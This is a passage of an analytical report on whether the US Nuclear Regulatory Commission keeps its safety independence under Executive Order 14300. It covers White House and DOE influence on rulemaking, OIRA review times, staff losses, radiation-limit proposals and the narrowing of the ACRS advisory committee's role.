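The order called for job cuts at the NRC but allowed some functions, such as licensing new reactors, to grow. People were already leaving, so the NRC was rewriting its whole rulebook with fewer staff. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026, and Camacho reported that about a third of those who left had accepted government-wide buyouts.

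In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target for the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). They planned to publish 21 proposed rules by the end of July. They had already missed the nine-month deadline for most of these, judging by the dates in the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In August the Commission gave its members only 10 or 15 working days to vote on each of 17 final rules and cut the usual extension from five days to two. A limit was reasonable, given how long commissioners used to take to vote, but 15 working days is not long for a complete revision of the radiation rules.

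The NRC was still issuing proposals in September, including the one described in Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Newsroom America reported that it finished some rules in October, including one on contested licensing hearings. But Murphy reported that the overhaul would run well into 2027, so the NRC finished only part of it by Trump's deadline.

### DOGE staff, the steering committee and the White House lawyers

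DOGE staff arrived at the NRC in the summer of 2025. Their leader, Adam Blake, had founded a solar company, and Ankur Bansal was president of a company that made software for real estate agents. Seth Cohen, a lawyer five years out of law school who had joined the government through DOGE, came with them and became DOE's chief counsel for nuclear policy in November. Career officials told ProPublica that the newcomers seemed to know little about nuclear law or policy.

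Cohen sits on a steering committee that oversees the rewriting of the rules. The other known members are David Taggart, the NRC's general counsel, and Michael King, its top career manager. Taggart came directly from DOE, where he was briefly acting general counsel. King replaced Mirela Gavrilas. Camacho reports that the NRC fired her, while ProPublica reports that she retired after being shut out of decisions. The committee comments on the staff's work and proposes changes to the rules, and Camacho reports that commissioners are under pressure to act on those proposals. A serving DOE official can therefore influence a draft before the commissioners vote on it. Unlike OIRA's reviews, the committee's work does not appear in any public log.

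The extent of these officials' power is less clear. At a DOE meeting in Idaho that summer, Cohen told colleagues to assume the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. His remark is good evidence of what he expected, but not of what the NRC did. Two DOE officials told Camacho that Blake had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item. Five federal officials said one of Blake's main tasks was to carry out the energy secretary's vision for nuclear policy. Both accounts may be true, since people who help decide what a draft contains have less need to tell commissioners how to vote on it.

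ProPublica also reported that Cohen handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor startup, at the NRC. The agency's ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules. Valar was one of three reactor companies then suing the NRC to escape its authority.

The White House disputes reports that its lawyers are helping to write the NRC's rules. According to ProPublica, NRC lawyers learned in October 2025 that Nicholas Gallagher and Sydney Volanski, whom it describes as lawyers from the Executive Office of the President, would join their work on the rules. Both are on the invitation to the regular rulemaking meetings, and Gallagher has taken part in discussions of the environmental rules. The White House answered that it had sent "zero lawyers" from the Executive Office to help write rules. Both accounts could be accurate if the two lawyers are formally employed elsewhere.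 ProPublica had earlier identified Gallagher as a DOGE operative at the General Services Administration. In its answer, the White House did not say whether the two attend the meetings.

### How long the reviews take

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) lists 20 reviews of NRC rules that OIRA had completed by 1 September 2026. These reviews took an average of 63 days. The three that began in 2025 averaged 156 days, and the 17 that began in 2026 averaged 47. Only one of those 17 took more than 90 days. The alliance gives a higher overall average of 70 days, apparently because it includes four unfinished reviews.

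| Rule | Stage | Sent to OIRA | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion machines | Proposed | 24 July 2025 | 211 |
| Exemptions from environmental review | Final | 24 October 2025 | 140 |
| Designs already authorised by DOE or the military | Proposed | 20 February 2026 | 11 |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed | 20 March 2026 | 104 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed | 20 May 2026 | 41 |
| Reactor licensing and siting | Proposed | 20 May 2026 | 41 |

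The average for 2025 is rough. The tracker omits a rule on expiry dates for regulations, which OIRA cleared in 53 days, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NRC Sunset Rule Final Rule* (2025). Including it would lower the average to about 130 days. But a rule on credit ratings that reached OIRA in September 2025 was still there almost a year later. Reviews have still clearly become faster. One likely reason is an October 2025 OIRA memo that, as Morgan Lewis noted, set shorter timelines for rules that reduce regulation. The memo can't be the whole explanation, because the exemptions from environmental review reached OIRA three days after it and took 140 days.

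The fusion rule would regulate fusion machines differently from conventional reactors. NRC staff sent a draft to the Commission in December 2024, before Trump took office, according to the NRC's *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status*. Camacho reported that the commissioners were ready to publish it in May 2025. The proposal reached OIRA in July and stayed there for seven months. The NRC published it on 26 February 2026.

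By contrast, OIRA took 11 days to clear the proposal on reactor designs that DOE or the military had already authorised. The White House had asked for this rule, which the NRC presents as carrying out a specific section of Executive Order 14300. Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* that the final version came out on 22 October, a month before the deadline.

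Size may explain some of the difference between the two. *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (NRC, 2026) lists ten parts of the NRC's regulations that the fusion proposal would amend, while the NRC's plan for the other proposal covered only one. But the radiation proposal also covers ten parts, and OIRA cleared it in 41 days. Another possible reason is that the fusion rule was among the first the NRC sent for review, when the procedure was new to the agency.

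Some of the delay occurs before proposals reach OIRA. In March 2026 the NRC planned to publish its radiation and reactor licensing proposals in late April, but it did not send them to OIRA until 20 May. The environmental review proposal is a clearer case of delay at the White House. The NRC sent it to OIRA on 20 March and hoped to publish it on 9 April, but OIRA did not finish its review until July.

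### What OIRA changed

The length of a review is a poor measure of White House influence. A draft may spend months at OIRA because officials there want it changed, or because nobody has read it yet. OIRA may clear a draft quickly because it left the safety questions to the NRC, or because the White House and DOE had already got what they wanted. Clark told agencies that coordinating policy before submitting a draft would help shorten the review. One person who knew of the exchanges told Camacho that OIRA's goal was "no daylight between the White House and the NRC". If OIRA achieves that, reviews will get shorter as White House influence grows.

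When OIRA finishes a review, it publishes a label that shows whether the draft changed, but not how. Once the NRC has published the rule, anyone can ask OIRA for the draft the NRC first submitted and for letters between senior officials at OIRA and the NRC. Comments from other agencies generally stay confidential, so comparing the first draft with the published rule would show what changed during the review, but often not who asked for the change.

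Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an NRC rule. The fusion rule would be a good place to start. An unofficial website hosts what appears to be a copy of the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* marked for White House review, and the NRC published its own version in February 2026. Both documents cover the rule's costs and benefits, so the comparison would also need the rule's draft text. The staff's December 2024 draft is not a good substitute, because the commissioners may have edited it before OIRA saw it. Even the draft OIRA received would not show any changes that DOE or White House officials had obtained while the NRC was still writing it.

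## Whether the Commission still makes its own safety decisions

On 3 September 2025, less than three months after Trump fired Hanson, senators asked the three remaining commissioners whether he might fire them too. Matthew Marzano, a Democrat, said it was a "possibility" if he refused, for safety reasons, to approve a reactor design the administration favoured. Bradley Crowell, also a Democrat, thought he could be fired "on any given day" and "for reasons unknown". David Wright, the Republican chair, did not answer directly but said he would stand by the "right decision" (Portuondo and Camacho, 2025, *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*).

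### Fear of dismissal

By May 2026 Crowell thought the threat was already having an effect. At another Senate hearing, Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland asked about morale at the NRC and whether staff felt able to raise safety concerns. Crowell replied that commissioners now have to "think a little bit twice about what they say" for fear of being fired, and that this "resonates down to the staff" (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, 2026).

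Crowell was describing what commissioners say, not how they vote. He is also a Democrat who once worked for Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat. But he took some risk by saying this in public. He still had his job eight months after saying he could lose it on any given day.

Ho Nieh, the chair, gave Senator Whitehouse a more positive answer. He said NRC staff "are not shy", and that before major votes he invites the technical staff to his office and asks whether they disagree with the proposal. He also said there was "no shadow commission" and that commissioners may depart from the steering committee's recommendations, but he gave no example of them doing so.

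Nieh testified on 13 May that, in his experience, OIRA's comments during White House review dealt with how the NRC explained the need for a rule and analysed its costs and benefits, and left the technical substance "largely intact". This is the most specific public account of what the review changes, and it supports the administration. But it does not cover the most important rules, those on radiation protection and reactor licensing, because the NRC sent those proposals to OIRA a week after he testified.

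NRC employees who spoke anonymously were much gloomier. Three current officials told Camacho that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. An official working on the new rules told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising anything the industry or the White House might dislike. These accounts mostly describe the atmosphere at the agency and are hard to check against particular decisions.

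Scott Morris, formerly the NRC's second-ranking career operations official, told ProPublica on the record that political operatives now had enough access to senior managers to "significantly influence decision-making". Because he voted for Trump twice and supports deregulation, he is harder to dismiss as a partisan than Crowell. However, he retired in May 2025, before the DOGE team arrived, so he did not see this himself.

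### Who is left to do the reviews

Crowell told the May hearing that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. If his figures are comparable with ProPublica's count from mid-February, about 67 people left and two joined over the next three months. ProPublica found that the losses were heaviest among reactor and materials safety staff and among people with at least ten years at the agency.

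Not everyone who left the NRC did so because of politics. Nieh cited better pay in the private sector, long commutes and the wish to work from home. Whitehouse, a critic of the White House's role at the NRC, acknowledged that a reviving industry was hiring the agency's experts. Commissioner Douglas Weaver said the NRC was trying to recruit about 80 people.

Staff losses affect independence, whatever their cause, because a commissioner who wants to refuse a licence needs engineers with enough time to find the problem. Crowell said the NRC was meeting its deadlines partly because applications were arriving roughly one at a time, and he doubted that this would last. Marzano, a former reactor operator, warned that the agency was "at risk of allowing schedule pressure to drive outcomes". One small sign of strain has already appeared in a licensing board case. ProPublica reports that NRC lawyers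 withdrew from it, citing "limited resources", and that the judge said this had not happened in more than 20 years.

### The "rubber stamp"

Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to create a faster route for reactor designs that DOE or the military had already tested. The NRC had to review only new risks, not those the other departments had already dealt with.

Soon after Trump signed the order, administration officials met Wright and senior NRC staff to discuss it. *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) cites three people with knowledge of the meeting who said the NRC would be expected to approve such reactors more or less automatically. Two of them said Adam Blake of DOGE had used the words "rubber stamp". At the September hearing, Wright confirmed the phrase but attributed it to Seth Cohen, the DOE lawyer, and said he had answered, "We don't rubber-stamp."

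The first report put the meeting in May, while Camacho later put it in early June. Someone familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had mischaracterised Cohen's remarks, and that Cohen was proposing that NRC staff join DOE's reviews so both agencies could assess safety at the same time.

NRC guidance issued in January 2026 fits that account, since it lets NRC staff observe a developer's work with DOE or the military, ask questions and comment on safety. But Cohen's remark in Idaho that summer about the NRC doing as it was told makes Wright's version easy to believe. Cohen may well have proposed joint reviews while expecting them to end in automatic approval.

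The NRC's final rule of October 2026 provides for much less than a rubber stamp. The agency already required companies to demonstrate that the safety features of a new kind of reactor work, for example with tests or a prototype. The rule lets them cite a DOE or military authorisation as part of that demonstration. An applicant that does so must:

- identify how the earlier authorisation satisfies the NRC's requirements;
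- show that any changes to the design, its hazards, its site or the safety assumptions also meet them.

The NRC still decides whether the evidence is good enough. Nieh told senators, for example, that the NRC would check whether data from DOE's fuel tests met NRC requirements but would not repeat the tests. All five commissioners said at the May hearing that they would re-examine an issue if they thought DOE or the military had not investigated it properly.

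The NRC received 136 comments on its April proposal. The Breakthrough Institute's comment asked the agency to state that information gets no "presumption of sufficiency" merely for coming from DOE. Its *Shared Data, Independent Review* also questioned whether the rule was needed, since companies could already submit such data. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the NRC responded to the comments by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement and by adding examples of the information they could use. This partly meets the Breakthrough Institute's first request, but the NRC still went ahead with the rule, presumably because the president had asked for one.

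The rule looks more like a compromise that everyone could accept than a refusal to follow the White House. It is weaker than the order, which would have had the NRC leave settled risks alone, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to make its own safety findings, so the commissioners could hardly have gone further in following it. OIRA cleared the proposal in 11 days, and Nieh said the rule "delivers the EO 14300 vision".

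NRC staff will decide case by case how closely to check DOE's work. Stephen Burns, the former chair, called the January guidance a "good thing" but told Camacho that the real test would be what the NRC did with designs DOE had approved. That test is still to come, because the rule took effect only around the end of November, but it may come soon. By May, DOE had cleared three test reactors to begin operating, and Nieh said the NRC was "exploring" how a reactor might move from DOE authorisation to a commercial licence, with a full NRC review.

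### Radiation limits

The proposed radiation rule is better evidence of White House influence. The NRC sets legal limits on radiation doses, and its ALARA requirements oblige companies to keep doses below those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable". On 15 July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the ALARA requirements with fixed dose thresholds that determine how much a company has to do. It also proposed letting companies average some workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, apply for higher limits on doses to the public.

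There is a reasonable case for a threshold. With one, a company knows when it has done enough, which is never quite clear under ALARA. The industry has long argued that ALARA is too burdensome and that somewhat higher doses would still be safe. Nieh told senators that the NRC's reforms were "eliminating unnecessary conservatism" to focus on what matters most for safety.

The idea came from outside the NRC, though. Executive Order 14300 required the agency to reconsider ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits instead. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright dropped DOE's own version of the principle. Camacho found that one reason given in the memo Wright signed was that this would "advance those discussions" with the NRC about relaxing its standards. ProPublica reported that Cohen, who sits on the NRC's steering committee, had been pushing to raise the amount of radiation that companies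 may release. Six months after DOE's decision, the NRC proposed much the same change. The NRC's experts may agree with the change on its merits, but DOE, which promotes nuclear power, was pressing for a looser safety standard before the NRC proposed one.

Two Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, wrote to Nieh about the proposal on 18 September. In the letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they supported efficient regulation but asked for the scientific basis for replacing ALARA, an analysis of the effects on workers' health, and ten years of exposure data. They said the NRC needed to show that the new rule would be safe, but did not claim that it would be unsafe.

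Kaptur and Murray also asked for the commissioners' vote sheets and for every formal objection NRC staff had filed against the new rules, with the managers' replies. The objections and replies would be better evidence than anonymous interviews because they would show whether engineers had raised specific safety problems and how managers responded. The letter gave Nieh 15 days to answer, and it is unclear whether he did.

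### Fewer outside reviews

On 17 November the NRC published a rule that narrows the work of the ACRS, its committee of outside safety experts. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* is the most detailed account, by Gayed (2026), an investment writer who strongly approves of the rule. He writes that the committee will no longer automatically review applications to keep existing reactors running, of which the NRC expects 85. It will need the Commission's approval to start general safety studies of its own. Its remit will exclude matters such as security and emergency planning outside the plant.

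The NRC argues that the law never required many of these reviews and that the experts' time is better spent on new designs. Greg Halnon, who chairs the ACRS, supported the change and said it was "reflective of our mission", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). His support is some evidence in the rule's favor, since it takes work away from his own committee.

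Ending compulsory review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards saves little time on licence renewals. Gayed cites an estimate of 87.5 hours of review per renewal, or about two weeks' work for one person. The NRC renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under a year while the review was still compulsory, so the committee can't have delayed that renewal much.

The committee can no longer start its own studies, which may matter more. An outside panel is most useful when it notices something the agency has missed or would prefer not to examine, and a panel that has to ask permission is less likely to do that. The Commission can still send the committee unusual cases, and the committee still advises on the largest rules. In July, after several closed meetings with NRC staff, it wrote to Nieh about the main reactor licensing proposal.

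### What was finished by the deadline

There were 27 rulemakings under Trump's order, according to the September letter, and the NRC was supposed to finish them by 23 November. In October, the NRC finished the rule on DOE and military designs, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The table shows the latest known stage of some of the main rules.

| Rule | Latest known stage |
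|---|---|
| Rules of practice | Final, November 2025 |
| Compulsory licensing hearings | Final, April 2026 |
| Designs authorised by DOE or the military | Final, October 2026 |
| Role of the ACRS | Published as final, November 2026; takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC withdraws it |
| Microreactors | Proposed, May 2026 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Reactor licensing and siting | Proposed, summer 2026 |

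The ACRS rule is a "direct final rule", which skips the proposal stage. The NRC would have to withdraw the rule if it received significant objections by 17 December.

The clearest public objection by a commissioner concerned an inspection programme, not one of these rules. For about thirty years the NRC has run mock attacks on nuclear plants to test their guards. In 2026 it decided to hand these exercises over to the plants' operators by the end of 2027. Senator Edward Markey, who wrote the 2005 law on these exercises, compared this to a student writing and grading his own exam, and said the law requires the Commission to conduct the exercises and keep them free of conflicts of interest.

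Marzano had raised the same legal problem in his vote. At the May hearing he said operators might be able to run the exercises well, "however, the law is the law", and that the NRC needed more legal analysis. His objection shows that a commissioner could openly question part of the overhaul and still be in office at the hearing. But the objection did not stop the change, so the White House had little reason to mind it.

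The public may not know if commissioners have objected to the new rules in similar terms. Nieh confirmed in May that the NRC now treats commissioners' votes on rules as internal deliberations. He agreed to give Whitehouse's committee a list of how each commissioner had voted.

### How much of the speed is due to the president

The NRC has become faster. In early 2026 it gave TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, a construction permit nine months ahead of schedule. The permit was the first in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water. The Robinson renewal was the quickest ever. The agency also finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for many kinds of reactor, nine months early.

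Earlier reforms deserve most of the credit for two of these. Congress ordered the work that became Part 53 in 2019, and Wright called the rule the culmination of that effort. The NRC finished the rule early, but Gayed notes that it had received no applications under Part 53 by November, so it had not yet licensed anything under the rule. TerraPower applied in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Its chief executive, whom Whitehouse quoted at the hearing, said the regulator had been a concern "four or five plus years ago" but that the company had begun to see progress even then.

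The case for presidential pressure is stronger for Robinson. The review met the 12-month limit in Executive Order 14300. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee, said the review took nearly half the time and money that had been normal two years earlier, and she credited the ADVANCE Act. Nieh also credited the Act with savings of about $6 million and 30 full-time posts in licensing. Both had reason to praise the Act, because Capito helped pass it and Nieh was speaking to the committee that had worked on it. Still, Trump chose Nieh as chair, and one might have expected him to give the president's order more credit.

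The ADVANCE Act and Trump's order came only ten months apart, and both required the NRC to work faster, so nobody can determine precisely how much each contributed. The order probably sped up some reviews by setting firm deadlines. But the NRC was already getting faster under commissioners whom the president could not freely dismiss, so it is hard to argue that faster licensing required presidential control over them.

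### Has the Commission refused anything?

At the May hearing, senators repeatedly asked the commissioners about their independence, but no commissioner mentioned a White House demand that the Commission had turned down. The nearest thing to a refusal on the public record is Wright's reply about rubber-stamping. That was a remark in a meeting, not a vote, and another person at least partly disputes it.

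This is weaker evidence of submission than it may seem. The three Republicans may agree with most of what Trump wants, and Crowell himself said that the order "doubles down" on work the NRC was already doing. A refusal could also be hard to see. If commissioners talked OIRA or DOE out of a bad idea while a rule was in draft, they would have no reason to announce it, and the secrecy around their votes would keep it from the public.

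Licensing decisions would be easier to judge, because OIRA does not review them and the NRC has to justify them in public. So far, the prominent ones have approved projects whose applicants were well prepared. The Commission has not yet had to decide publicly whether to license a reactor that the White House badly wants but that NRC staff have found unsafe.
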